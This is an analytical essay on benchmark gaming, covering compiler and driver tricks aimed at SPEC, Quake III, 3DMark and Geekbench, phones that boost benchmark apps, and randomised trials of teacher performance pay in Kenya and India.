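The 1992 integer suite included eqntott, which turns logical equations into tables of true and false values. It spent much of its time in a few lines that compared lists of small numbers. Compiler writers found they could make the program load several of these numbers at once and compare them together, a form of *vectorisation*. By Mashey's estimate, this raised the overall integer score by 20%. The suite had six programs, so eqntott must have become about three times as fast.

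In January 1996, Intel (1996) announced that an error in a test version of its compiler had inflated SPECint92 results for its faster Pentium and Pentium Pro processors by about 10%. Intel's competitor Motorola had discovered the error, according to Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (2015). Cliff Click, a Motorola engineer, explained in a newsgroup that SPEC's checks had missed it because, with the input SPEC supplied, an incorrectly compiled program could leave a loop too early and still print the right answer.

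Intel apologised and promised corrected figures within ten days. It said the total effect of the eqntott optimisation was 15–18% of the score. If the faulty results were 10% too high, a correct version would still have added roughly 5–7%, all of it from one program. Correcting the bug therefore left open whether the optimisation belonged in the results.

Intel had already defended including the optimisation, saying that other vendors used it too and that it wanted a fair comparison. This is a plausible account of how such tuning spreads. Once a few vendors have gained 15% from a trick, a vendor that refuses to use it looks slower to buyers who read only the average. Intel also encouraged buyers to switch to SPEC's 1995 suite, which did not include eqntott.

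### Mashey's seven steps

Three days after Intel's announcement, Mashey set out a scale from ordinary tuning to dishonesty. All but the first two steps require control of the compiler.

| Step | What people do | Mashey's example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn on a simple set of standard optimisations | Many customers work this way |
| 2 | Study where the program spends its time and choose flags to suit it | Some customers with heavy computing work do this |
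| 3 | Use the benchmark to find and fix weaknesses in the compiler | Everybody does it, and it is good if other programs also gain |
| 4 | Add new compiler options | Reasonable if they have general use, worse if they suit only one benchmark |
| 5 | Add an optimisation aimed at the benchmark that does little elsewhere | eqntott and the i860 string copy |
| 6 | Make the compiler recognise the benchmark itself | A Fortran compiler looked for the name "DONGARRA", assumed the program was the Linpack benchmark and produced perfect code |
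| 7 | Produce code that is wrong in general but works on the benchmark | A compiler's Dhrystone code crashed if somebody moved the string to a different, perfectly legal address |

Linpack's "DONGARRA" refers to Jack Dongarra, who co-wrote it. On Mashey's scale, step 3 is real improvement, step 5 is coaching, and steps 6 and 7 are manipulation, although he did not use those terms. He left matrix300 off the scale because a general advance in compilers had happened to make it ineffective as a benchmark.

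Click disagreed about eqntott, pointing out that loading several small numbers at once is the right approach for other work, such as applying a filter to a large image. Mashey replied that he had no objection to a general optimisation that sped up eqntott and plenty of other code, but everything he had seen suggested that compilers were looking for very precise patterns. Click accepted that, for safety, compilers usually applied the optimisation only to code that closely matched eqntott.

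They therefore agreed about the technique and differed mainly over how to classify it. The same transformation can count as progress or gaming, depending on how many programs trigger it in a given compiler. Mashey acknowledged that the boundary was fuzzy. It is also hard for buyers to check, because the score doesn't show how narrowly an optimisation applies. They would need to examine the compiled code or test many other programs.

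### Intel and xalancbmk in 2024

Nearly three decades later, SPEC ruled on a similar case, the transformation in Intel's compiler that relied on advance knowledge of the code and data of xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats, such as web pages. Tom's Hardware reported that the more than 2,600 flagged results came mostly from systems with Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors. The affected compiler versions were 2022.0 through 2023.0.

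SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimisation, to encourage optimisations that apply widely. News reports called the existing results invalid, but SPEC left them in its database for historical reference.

According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, the technology site Phoronix, which estimated the 9% gain in the speed score, put the gain in the throughput score at only about 4%. Each score averages ten programs, so these gains mean that xalancbmk ran about 2.4 times as fast in the speed test and about 1.5 times as fast in the throughput test. Neither Intel nor SPEC immediately answered TechRadar's request for more information.

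One of the flagged pages, SPEC (2023), gives throughput results for a server that its maker, xFusion, tested with Intel's compiler. The overall score was 282, and the xalancbmk result was 449. If the 4% estimate applied to this machine, the overall score without the optimisation would have been about 271 and the xalancbmk result about 303. The 449 does not look suspicious by itself, since the other nine results ranged from 149 to 580. ServeTheHome's comparison with a newer server was more revealing because it covered two compiler versions. ServeTheHome also noted that SPEC added its warning only after Intel had removed the optimisation.

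These records are strong evidence of how vendors can raise a score, since they identify the program, the code transformation and often the size of the gain. They are little help in estimating how often vendors do this. The 2,600 results all involved one optimisation in one vendor's compiler, so they are closer to one case than to 2,600. Nobody knows how many similar optimisations went unnoticed, or how many compiler teams refused to add one. Competitors also have more reason to expose a rival's trick than to publicise an honest improvement, so the known cases make the industry look worse than it is.

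### The rules for SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC released its next suite in May 2026, after its committee considered more than 70 applications and turned 38 of them into 52 benchmarks. *SPEC CPU2026 (2026)*, a technical comparison of the suites, explains that only three of the 19 integer programs kept names from 2017, and even those have new code and inputs. xalancbmk was removed. Replacing programs makes old tricks useless, and SPEC did this from early on. When someone at the launch of the 1992 suite complained about having just got used to the 1989 programs, a SPEC member answered that changing them every few years helped to stay ahead of the tuning. The two latest suites, however, were nine years apart, compared with three years then.

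Each program also has less influence in the new suite. The integer speed score now averages results from 13 programs, so making one of them 2.4 times as fast would raise the score by about 7% instead of 9%. In *SPEC CPU*, the suite's developers (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) acknowledge criticism that earlier suites contained programs vulnerable to optimisations that did not carry over to other systems. They now report results from vendors' compilers separately from those of open-source compilers such as GCC and LLVM, whose code anyone can inspect.

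SPEC also limits how much testers can adjust the compiler for each program. By 1993, vendors were choosing separate compiler flags for every program, and one vendor set 18 parameters for a single program. Under the current rules, testers must publish a *base* score. To get it, they must use the same flags for all programs written in the same language, with a few exceptions. They may also publish a *peak* score, with settings chosen for each program. Even for the peak score, flags must not refer to the names of a benchmark's files, variables or routines.

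The most important change concerns benchmark specials. SPEC now provides four tests for deciding whether an optimisation is one:

- **Test A** looks for proof that it is. One kind of proof is that the compiler recognises a SPEC program by its name or location. Others are that the compiler contains parts of the program or its data, or that the optimisation depends on information that could have come only from a SPEC benchmark.
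- **Test B** looks for proof that it is not. The optimisation must make at least one independently written piece of real-world code more than 1.75% faster, comparing the median of ten runs with it on and ten with it off.
- **Test C** lists signs of a special, such as conditions so specific that no real program would reasonably meet them.
- **Test D** lists signs of a legitimate optimisation, such as benefits for very different pieces of code or acceptance into an open-source compiler.

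If only one of A and B succeeds, that one decides the question. If both or neither succeed, the committee weighs the signs in C and D. SPEC must be able to inspect the code behind any evidence. Nobody may design a supposedly real program to resemble a benchmark.

Test B checks whether a gain transfers to code outside the suite. Using the median of ten runs makes it unlikely that one lucky timing will decide the result. But the requirement is weak. An optimisation that made a SPEC program 2.4 times as fast and a single independent program 2% faster would still pass. The independent code may also be just part of a program. If that part takes up a tenth of the running time, a gain of 1.75% there speeds up the whole program by less than 0.2%. A vendor can also search through thousands of programs for one suitable example, and test B does not require it to report how many failed.

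### Old cases under the new rules

These rules apply only to results from the 2026 suite, but the older cases are useful for testing them. The Linpack trick would fail test A because the compiler searched for a name. The Dhrystone code that crashed and Intel's faulty version of the eqntott optimisation would both break a more basic rule, that optimisations must produce correct code for a class of programs larger than the benchmarks. Cache blocking would easily pass test B because it speeds up ordinary matrix programs.

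The i860 string copy is harder to classify. Mashey's description does not suggest that the compiler looked for Dhrystone's name, and a real program might gain if it often copied a short, fixed string. A general method for copying such strings would probably be legitimate, but a version that worked only for 30 characters would show the signs in test C. The rules call such choices "magic numbers", and an optimisation is easier to defend if a similar number also works well for a real program.

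Test B would turn Click and Mashey's argument into an experiment, given a correct version of the eqntott optimisation. Somebody could compile an image filter with and without the optimisation and measure the difference in speed. If the compiler recognised only code almost identical to eqntott, the filter would run no faster.

SPEC's objection to the xalancbmk optimisation closely resembles the part of test A about information from a benchmark. That would normally be enough to ban the optimisation. The new rules leave less room for dispute, but the committee would still have to use its judgement if Intel could show a gain of more than 1.75% in one independent program, because the optimisation would then satisfy both test A and test B.

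SPEC's rules also depend on people following them. SPEC assumes testers are honest and employs no independent auditor. It encourages vendors to submit results for committee review before publication, but vendors may publish elsewhere without review if they obey the rules. Any SPEC member can then ask for the complete result files, which must be available within ten working days.

Reviewers from competing companies have the expertise and the motive to find each other's tricks, as Motorola did with eqntott. But the xFusion result had been on SPEC's website for about ten months before the warning appeared, and more than 2,600 results with the same problem had passed through the system. A reviewer who checks the declared settings and reproduces the score can miss an optimization written into the compiler for the benchmark, because it will produce the same high score each time.

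### Did SPEC also improve compilers?

Mashey conjectured that SPEC had encouraged better compiler technology, at least compared with the "silliness" of tuning for Dhrystone and similar programs. The improvement would come at step 3 of his scale, where a compiler team finds out why a real program runs slowly and fixes the cause, which also speeds up other programs with the same weakness. Madhav and colleagues say that SPEC deliberately favours widely used software so that work on the benchmarks will help the people who use that software.

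It is plausible that SPEC led compiler teams to make general improvements, but the cases do not prove it. Cache blocking helped real programs, but Mashey described it as already spreading in the late 1980s, when SPEC was only beginning. SPEC may have sped up its adoption, or SPEC scores may simply have reflected it. Church and Alonso report that processor ratings grew by a factor of 50,000 over 40 years, but this figure includes hardware improvements and does not show what would have happened without SPEC. A better test would be to compile old and new programs from outside the suites with compilers from successive years and run them all on one machine. If SPEC had led to general improvements, those programs should have become faster along with the benchmarks.

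The evidence for a smaller benefit is firmer. While preparing programs for the 2026 suite, SPEC's engineers found problems and sent fixes to the original open-source projects, so people who use those programs can benefit without looking at a score.

A company that designs its computers only to raise their score on the suite can also have little reason to make useful improvements. In 1997, Mashey described experiments with Silicon Graphics' Origin computers that made the second-level cache four times as large or 1.5 times as fast, or improved the main memory. These changes could noticeably speed up large programs, but they barely affected the SPECint95 score, because the benchmark's programs mostly fitted into the small cache on the processor chip.

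## Case records: drivers, phones and browsers tuned to published tests

SPEC gives testers source code, so a vendor can tune its compiler before the test. Most programs reach users already compiled, so a firm that wants one to run faster has to change other software on the machine, such as the driver that operates the graphics card, the software that sets a phone's clock speed, or the browser that runs a web page's code. Engineers can make such software recognise a particular benchmark, or adjust it until the benchmark runs well.

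### ATI's driver and Quake III

In 2001, many reviewers judged a graphics card by how many frames it could draw per second in the shooting game Quake III Arena. The review site HardOCP called the game "the de facto 3D benchmark in the world" (quoted by Smith). ATI, a Canadian chip company, had just launched the Radeon 8500 to compete with Nvidia's GeForce3 Ti 500. In *Radeon 8500 vs. Ti500*, Weinand reported a Quake III test that the Radeon narrowly won.

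HardOCP then used a small program to change every "Quake" to "Quack" in a copy of the game. According to Neowin's *ATI drivers geared for Quake 3*, the renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same computer with the same driver. Since only the name had changed, the driver must have been checking for it.

Tom's Hardware's *RADEON 8500* explained that when the driver found the name, it changed how the card handled MIP maps, which are copies of a surface image at several sizes. A card normally uses the small, coarse copies for distant surfaces, where the loss of detail hardly shows. Using them closer to the viewer saves work but blurs the picture. In Quake III, the frame rate rose noticeably and the image became visibly worse.

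ATI denied cheating and blamed a bug. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended the company because it had given reviewers the same driver as everybody else, so players got the same frame rates. The article also blamed reviewers for relying so heavily on one game. That criticism is fair, but ATI had not told players that it was trading image quality for speed, and anyone comparing two frame rates would assume that both cards were drawing equally good pictures.

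ATI soon released a new driver. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that with it the Radeon's image quality matched the GeForce3's and the two cards' speeds differed by less than 4%. ATI seems to have recovered much of the 15% of speed lost in the renamed game without reducing image quality, although the reviewers' computers and settings differed. ATI also said that its other Quake III optimisations now worked beyond the benchmark, in every game built on the same engine. In one of these, Wolfenstein, the Radeon was only 3% slower than the GeForce3.

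### Nvidia's driver and 3DMark03

3DMark03, a graphics benchmark from the Finnish company Futuremark, played scenes with a fixed camera path. In May 2003, the review sites ExtremeTech and Beyond3D used a developers' version to move the camera off that path. Parts of the picture were missing or corrupted with Nvidia's driver.

Futuremark's audit found that Nvidia's driver detected 3DMark03 in several ways. The driver added fixed *clipping planes*, boundaries beyond which the card drew nothing. Nvidia could place them just outside the view because it knew the camera's path in advance. The driver also replaced some of the benchmark's shaders, the small programs that calculate the position and colour of what appears on screen.

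Renaming the file might not expose a driver that recognises shaders, so Futuremark changed the benchmark's code just enough to defeat the detection. The score of Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell by 24.1%. The score of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro fell by 1.9%, almost all of it in one scene. ATI said its driver had reordered the instructions in two shaders without altering the picture, as it would for a real game, and promised to remove the reordering.

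Nvidia first suggested that Futuremark had designed the test to make Nvidia's cards look bad. In a joint statement with Nvidia in June, Futuremark called the driver design an application-specific optimisation, not a cheat. The clipping planes were still no use in a real game, because the player decides where to look and the driver cannot know in advance which parts of the scene to leave out.

### Phones that recognised benchmark apps

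A phone's chip can run very fast for a short time, but doing so drains the battery and heats the chip. Manufacturers therefore limit its speed, but can relax the limits for particular apps.

In July 2013, the review site AnandTech found that one version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran its graphics processor at 533 MHz in certain benchmark apps but at no more than 480 MHz in games, a difference of 11%. The phone's software contained a list of benchmark apps and the word "BenchmarkBooster". Samsung replied that some of its own apps, such as the camera and browser, could also use the higher speed, and that it had lowered the limit for some games to prevent overloading. Even if that was true, the benchmarks were run at a speed that those games could not use.

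Ars Technica repeated the renaming experiment that October on Samsung's Galaxy Note 3. When the benchmark Geekbench ran under its own name, the phone kept its main processor at 2.3 GHz even when idle, but it let the processor slow down as usual for a renamed copy. Scores were up to 20% higher under the original name. AnandTech surveyed other Android phones the same month and found similar behaviour at most of the manufacturers it checked, though it generally put the benefit at no more than 5% for processor tests and less than 10% for graphics.

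Futuremark removed several Samsung and HTC phones from its rankings. Samsung dropped the practice in a later software update, and in 2019 it agreed to a $13.4 million settlement with Galaxy S4 buyers who had sued over the benchmarks.

The largest effect came from Huawei's phones in 2018. UL, which by then owned Futuremark, compared the public version of its 3DMark app with a private version that ran the same tests under another name. The public version scored up to 47% higher. UL removed the phones from its rankings, and Huawei said it would let users switch on the faster mode. Any app could then use the extra speed, but the phone would run hotter and drain its battery faster, which the score does not measure.

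In 2022, users discovered that Samsung's Game Optimizing Service slowed down many games and other apps but not benchmarks. When testers gave a benchmark the name of a popular game, its score fell. Geekbench's developer removed four generations of Galaxy S phones from its rankings, and Samsung released an update that let users avoid the slowdown.

Renaming a program's file can show that other software treats the program differently, but not why. TechPowerUp reported that an ATI driver recognised the graphics test FurMark by its file name and ran it much more slowly than earlier drivers had. FurMark could make some of ATI's cards overheat or crash, so the driver probably slowed it to protect them.

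### Google's browser team and Octane

A benchmark can also distort a product that does not detect when it is being tested. Google's V8 team builds the Chrome browser's engine for running JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. In 2012 Google released Octane, a suite of 17 JavaScript tests that grew out of the V8 team's own suite. Mozilla Hacks' *No Single Benchmark for the Web* welcomed Octane, especially because it included a real PDF viewer, but warned that Google was setting a high goal by presenting one suite as the benchmark for the modern web.

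Octane was useful at first. According to V8's *Retiring Octane*, it led engine developers to speed up heavy calculations they had neglected, until JavaScript became a realistic alternative to C++ or Java for some applications. It also led to better *garbage collection*, the process that frees memory a program no longer needs, so browsers paused less often. By 2015, most engines had the optimisations needed for a high score. Further work to raise scores helped real pages less and less, and sometimes harmed them.

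| Technique | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inlining | Copies a function's code to the place that calls it, saving the cost of the call | Settings chosen for Octane increased compilation time and memory use in real applications |
| Pretenuring | Puts objects that are likely to last straight into long-term memory | Rules derived from Octane slowed modern frameworks such as Ember |
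| Faster `instanceof` | Speeds up a check on what kind of object a program is handling | A version tailored to a few Octane cases significantly slowed applications on Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers |
| Comparison shortcut | Exploits a bug in one Octane test, which compared two whole objects as if they were numbers | It raised performance on Octane by about 15% and had no effect on real pages |
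| Lazy parsing | Puts off analysing code until the page needs it | It helps most real sites load faster, but Octane seemed to penalise it |

The comparison shortcut is a clear case of coaching. The 15% gain probably refers to the test with the bug, not the whole suite. Octane combines its 17 results in a geometric mean, so one test would have to run almost 11 times as fast to raise the total by 15%. A 15% gain on that test alone would raise the total by less than 1%.

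Inlining and pretenuring, by contrast, can help real programs. The harm came from choosing their settings to suit Octane. The V8 team compared where the engine spent its time on Octane and on real sites, and found that Octane mostly tested how fast code ran once it was ready. Most real sites spent more time in the parser and compiler, which read and translate the code before it runs. More elaborate translation saves time if the code runs millions of times, as in a benchmark, but can waste time if a visitor reads one page and leaves.

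In 2017, Google retired Octane. By then the V8 team was testing changes on recordings of about 25 real websites, including Facebook, Wikipedia and Reddit. The team also used Speedometer, a benchmark built from small applications in common web frameworks, because it made the engine do work much like that of the real sites. Over about a year, page loads became 10–20% faster on average. The V8 team reported that the same optimisations raised Speedometer scores by 20–30%, while 9to5Google reported a rise of 25–35% between Chrome versions 49 and 56.

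The V8 team's account of the harm is credible because the team was criticising its own benchmark and its own earlier work, but it did not say how large most of the slowdowns were. The improvement in page loads also calls for some caution because the team had used real pages to choose what to optimise. The team only predicted that other modern sites would gain too. The rise in Speedometer scores supports that prediction, though many of the test sites used the same frameworks as Speedometer.

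### Intel's tool and Geekbench 6

In March 2026, Intel released its Binary Optimization Tool with a new line of desktop processors. A compiled program, or binary, usually has to run on many kinds of processor, so its instructions may not be ideal for any one of them. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's Binary Optimization Tool tested and explained* describes how Intel runs a chosen program in its laboratory, looks for places where the processor loses time, and prepares better instructions. The tool then replaces the original instructions with these on the user's computer, without help from the program's developer.

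Intel has to prepare each program separately. Intel (2026) listed 12 games and one other program, Geekbench 6, which it marked as a "Proof of Concept". Geekbench runs everyday tasks, such as compressing files and editing photographs, and combines the results into overall scores.

Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, found that the tool raised some Geekbench task scores by up to 40% and overall scores by up to 8%. The company couldn't yet tell whether the tool had been on during a test, so it put a "may be invalid" warning on every result from a processor that supported the tool, including results from people who had never switched it on.

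Primate Labs then tested an MSI laptop with one of Intel's Core Ultra 9 processors. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel's Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* gives the overall results:

| Geekbench version and score | Tool off | Tool on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3, one core | 2,955 | 3,119 | +5.5% |
| 6.3, all cores | 16,786 | 17,705 | +5.5% |
| 6.7, one core | 2,938 | 2,937 | 0.0% |
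| 6.7, all cores | 16,892 | 17,045 | +0.9% |

The tool identified programs by *checksum*, a number calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one byte almost always changes the checksum. Intel had prepared instructions for version 6.3 but not for the newer 6.7, so the tool did not change 6.7. Primate Labs treats scores from the two versions as comparable, so running 6.7 could show the score without the tool's changes, just as renaming Quake III had shown its performance without special treatment.

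Several tasks in version 6.3 gained nothing, but Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* reports gains of 24.6% for removing an object from a photograph and 28.5% for HDR, the processing of images with a wide range of brightness. Primate Labs ran the HDR task 100 times and counted the instructions. The tool had vectorised much of the code, as compilers had done with eqntott. Scalar instructions, which work on one value each, fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion, and vector instructions rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. The total, which includes other kinds of instruction, fell by 14%, from about 1.26 trillion to 1.08 trillion.

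These counts suggest that the tool did not skip any of the calculation. Primate Labs found that each new vector instruction worked on eight values, so about 17 billion more of them could do the work of 136 billion scalar instructions. That is close to the number of scalar instructions that had disappeared, about 135 billion.

The change went further than Intel had disclosed. PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance* quotes an analysis in which Primate Labs noted that Intel's public documents described only reordering code, a much simpler technique. Primate Labs' main objection was that the tool supported so few programs. Geekbench deliberately contains code of varying quality, as ordinary applications do, so running a version optimized for one processor meant "measuring peak rather than typical performance".

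The tool also delayed the start of Geekbench by 40 seconds on the first run and 2 seconds on later runs, and the score does not include this wait. A 5.5% speedup shortens a task by about 5.2%, so the task would have to take at least 38 seconds without the tool to make up for the 2-second delay, and nearly 13 minutes to make up for the 40-second delay.

In April, Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6.7* (2026) added a check for the tool, and the company's website now marks results obtained with it as invalid. Nasir notes in *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores* that these results will be marked invalid even if Intel later prepares instructions for version 6.7. If testers use the new version, Primate Labs no longer has to treat every result from the affected processors as suspect.

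### Tuning programs that people use

Intel had a better defence than ATI or the phone makers. HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* notes that Intel told reviewers about the Geekbench optimisation in advance, almost apologetically. The tool was off by default, and users had to open an advanced menu to find it. Intel also said programs still produced the same output. Robert Hallock of Intel told Tom's Hardware that the company had included Geekbench to show what the tool might do outside games, and acknowledged that gains in real applications might differ.

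The games did run faster. Tom's Hardware tested 10 of the 12 supported games on two processors, and frame rates rose by an average of 8.3% on one and 7.5% on the other. Shadow of the Tomb Raider ran 18% faster on one of them, while Cyberpunk 2077 gained only about 2%. In June 2026, Intel's *Higher FPS, Smoother Gameplay* announced support for seven more games, with an average gain of 12% in the company's own tests.

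HotHardware argued that owners of these processors should use the tool wherever they can, so the faster results are in a sense the processors' true performance. PC Gamer's *Geekbench warns that Intel's BOT tool for the new Arrow Lake Plus* added that all processors translate a program's instructions into an internal form anyway. But processors do that for every program, whereas Intel's tool helps only programs that Intel has prepared. Under SPEC's rules for its 2026 suite, recognising the benchmark in this way would be evidence of a benchmark special.

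Makers of graphics drivers have long tuned their products for individual games, and PC Gamer's *I've tested Intel's new Binary Optimization Tool* also compares Intel's tool to this practice. A higher frame rate with the same picture directly benefits someone who plays Shadow of the Tomb Raider. Geekbench edits photographs only to measure speed, and its score is useful only as a guide to other programs, which Intel's optimisation did not speed up. Club386's *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection, flagging invalid benchmark runs* therefore supported the warning on Geekbench scores while advising players to switch the tool on.

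Game results can mislead in the same way when reviewers use them to predict performance in other games. Tom's Hardware observed that Intel's first list consisted of games popular with people who benchmark computers, and suspected that this was why it included Cyberpunk 2077 despite the game's small gain. Suppose a review tests only supported games and finds an average gain of 8%. A buyer who spends a tenth of their playing time on such games, and gets the same 8% there, would gain about 0.8% overall. Reviewers could avoid this by publishing results with the tool on and off, and by including games that Intel has not tuned.

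## Randomised experiments on rewarding a score

Google's engineers could measure how tuning for Octane affected real web pages, but nobody knows how fast browsers would have become if Octane had never existed. The records on compilers, drivers and phones have the same gap. A randomised experiment avoids it by using a lottery to decide who can earn a reward. If the lottery picks half of a group of schools, the two halves differ beforehand only by chance, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the reward.

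Unless a lottery decides who is offered a reward, it is hard to separate the reward's effect from the reasons for introducing it. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer pointed out in *Teacher Incentives* (2003) that authorities are likely to introduce rewards where teachers are doing worse than expected, and such schools might have changed anyway. A lottery can show that the reward raised the score, but experimenters need a second test to find out whether pupils learned more.

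### Prizes for teachers in western Kenya

In 1998, the Dutch charity International Child Support offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in Busia and Teso, two districts of western Kenya. A lottery selected the schools from 100 that the education ministry considered particularly in need of help, and Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) compared them with the other 50. Teachers there were hard to dismiss, their pay depended mostly on education and experience, and they missed about 20% of school days.

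The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21–43% of a month's pay. Every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received the same prize. Some prizes went to the schools with the highest average scores on the government's district exams and others to the schools that had improved most. In all, 24 of the 50 schools could win.

The charity did not want schools to raise their averages by pushing weak pupils out, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. It gave absent pupils 15 out of 100 in each multiple-choice subject, where guessing would earn about 25, and zero for the English essay. Before the programme, about a fifth of pupils did not take the exams, which cost a family about $2.

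Suppose 16 pupils in a class of 20 score 40 on a multiple-choice exam and the other 4 stay away. The class average for the prize is

$$\frac{16\times40+4\times15}{20}=35$$

If the 4 absent pupils attend and guess, they score 25 each and the average rises to 37, although nobody has learned anything. To get the same increase by teaching, the school would have to raise the other 16 pupils' marks by 2.5 each. The average among pupils who sat the exam falls from 40 to 37, so a newspaper that published only that average would report a decline.

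The effects were larger in the programme's second year. Some teachers had not realised until the first prize-giving that absent pupils reduced their chances.

| Outcome in the second year | Difference between prize schools and the others |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Pupils sitting the government exams | +7.0 percentage points |
| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 points, within chance |
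| Marks on the government exams | +0.14 standard deviations, borderline |
| Marks on the charity's unrewarded exams | −0.02 standard deviations, within chance |
| Teachers present at school | +0.2 points, within chance |
| Pupils given homework the day before | −0.8 points, within chance |
| Headmasters reporting extra exam preparation | +7.4 points |

Glewwe and colleagues worked out how much of the gain on the prize formula came from attendance. Let $p$ be the share of pupils who sit the exams and $T$ their average mark. An absent pupil averages 12.9 across the seven subjects, so a small change in the school's average is

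$$\Delta F\approx(T-12.9)\,\Delta p+p\,\Delta T$$

In the second year $T$ was 38 and $p$ was 0.59. The prizes raised $p$ by 0.07 and $T$ by 1.66 marks. Attendance therefore added about 1.76 marks to the average, or 64% of the gain, and better exam results added 0.98. The extra exam-takers seem to have done better than the guessers in the example, since there was no sign in their earlier scores that they were unusually weak.

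More pupils took the exam, but all the extra exam-takers were already enrolled. The charity had hoped to reduce dropping out, and the dropout rate did not fall. It would still be harsh to call the increase gaming, because the charity had set the penalty to keep pupils in the exam.

The charity's own exams, which served as a second test, consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions in the second year, whereas the government exams were almost entirely multiple choice. The estimated effect on the charity's exams was close to zero, with a margin of error from about −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations. A modest real gain is therefore possible. The difference between the effects on the two sets of exams could also be due to chance, so these scores alone do not prove inflation.

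Other details suggest coaching. In the charity's second-year English exam, pupils in prize schools did better on the harder multiple-choice questions relative to the fill-in questions. Teachers often told pupils in preparation sessions not to leave multiple-choice answers blank. Over the two years, the largest gains on the government exams came in geography, history and Christian religion, where memorising arguably helps most. The preparation sessions, held in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, included some ordinary lessons but more practice on old exam questions than pupils had in normal class time.

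Interviews alone would have made the programme look better. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports of their homework showed no increase.

After the prizes ended, the prize schools lost their advantage on the prize formula and their extra attendance at exams. In 2003, Glewwe and colleagues interpreted the fading gains as a sign that teachers had raised that year's marks in ways that sacrificed lasting learning. By 2010, they were more cautious about the exam marks, which were still slightly higher in the former prize schools but estimated too imprecisely to tell whether the gains had lasted.

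The trial also did not find that pupils learned less of anything else. Glewwe and colleagues suggested that the programme may have given poorer pupils some of the exam practice that richer ones already had. In the first year, the charity disqualified one school for helping pupils cheat, but answer patterns at other schools gave little reason to suspect cheating.

### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

A larger trial in India had much better results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 rural government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. A lottery gave 100 schools bonuses based on the scores of each teacher's own pupils, 100 a bonus based on the whole school's average score, and 100 no bonus. The average bonus was meant to be about 3% of annual pay.

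In the first year, the bonus in rupees was

$$\text{bonus}=500\times(\text{average gain in percentage points}-5)$$

with nothing for a gain of 5 points or less. A teacher whose pupils improved by 9 points would receive 2,000 rupees, about a quarter of a month's salary. The threshold allowed for what pupils forget over the summer before the starting test, and the second year's formula did without it.

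Because the bonus depended on the average and had no upper limit, progress by any pupil could increase it. A pupil who missed the final test was given a gain of zero in the first year and a loss of 5 points in the second. No pupil could be given a lower score than that, so teachers could not gain by keeping a weak pupil away from the test. Outside teams ran the tests and marked them centrally.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in Telugu, the local language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, two subjects for which teachers received no bonus. Pupils gained regardless of their starting scores.

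Muralidharan and Sundararaman also checked whether teachers had merely drilled pupils on familiar questions. About 30% of the questions were "conceptual", meaning they tested a skill in an unfamiliar way, while the rest resembled textbook exercises. The bonus schools did better on both kinds. Their pupils scored 3.9 percentage points higher on new questions and 4.3 points higher on questions that had appeared in an earlier test. The gains were also similar on multiple-choice questions (4.2 points) and other questions (3.7 points).

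These comparisons make drilling an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. However, the conceptual questions were part of the tests that determined the bonus, and the science and social studies tests, which did not affect the bonus, covered other subjects. The pupils took no unrewarded mathematics test, so the trial cannot measure score inflation in mathematics as directly as the Kenyan exams could.

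The gains in mathematics and language statistically accounted for those in science and social studies. A pupil who reads better can learn more from a social studies book, even if the teaching of the subject hasn't changed. In the multitask model, this is the case where rewarded and unrewarded work complement each other.

As in Kenya, the bonuses did not bring more teachers to school. About a quarter were absent in both groups, and observers found similar shares actively teaching. In interviews, however, teachers in bonus schools reported doing more before the tests:

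| What teachers reported, unprompted | Bonus schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Extra homework | 42% | 20% |
| Practice tests | 30% | 14% |
| Classes outside school hours | 16% | 5% |
| Special attention to weaker pupils | 20% | 7% |

The Kenyan interviews are a reason to distrust such answers. In India, though, pupils tended to gain more when their teachers reported extra classes, classwork or practice tests, which makes the reports more believable. Kenyan schools used similar practice tests and extra classes, so the same activity may have been coaching in Kenya and useful teaching in India.

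In a parallel part of the experiment, 200 more schools received either an extra teacher on a temporary contract or a grant for materials. Their pupils gained 0.09 standard deviations over two years, compared with 0.22 for pupils in the bonus schools, and the bonuses cost about 25% less.

### Five years of bonuses

A second lottery chose half of the bonus schools to continue for five years. In *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) followed pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under the scheme. Where teachers earned individual bonuses, these pupils scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.35 higher in language than pupils in schools without bonuses. They also scored 0.52 higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies, although teachers earned no bonuses for those subjects.

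In mathematics, pupils in schools where scores were rewarded answered 36.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 27.4% in the other schools. That advantage of 9.2 percentage points was slightly smaller than their 10.3-point advantage on repeated questions. If teachers had mainly been drilling old questions, the advantage on new ones should have been much smaller.

The five-year figures come from a single year group, and by the end more than half of the original pupils had left or missed the test. That proportion was similar with and without bonuses, so these losses probably did not cause the difference. Nearly 70% of teachers had moved to other schools in the fifth year. Most of the pupils' final teachers were therefore new to the scheme, which may have reduced its effect.

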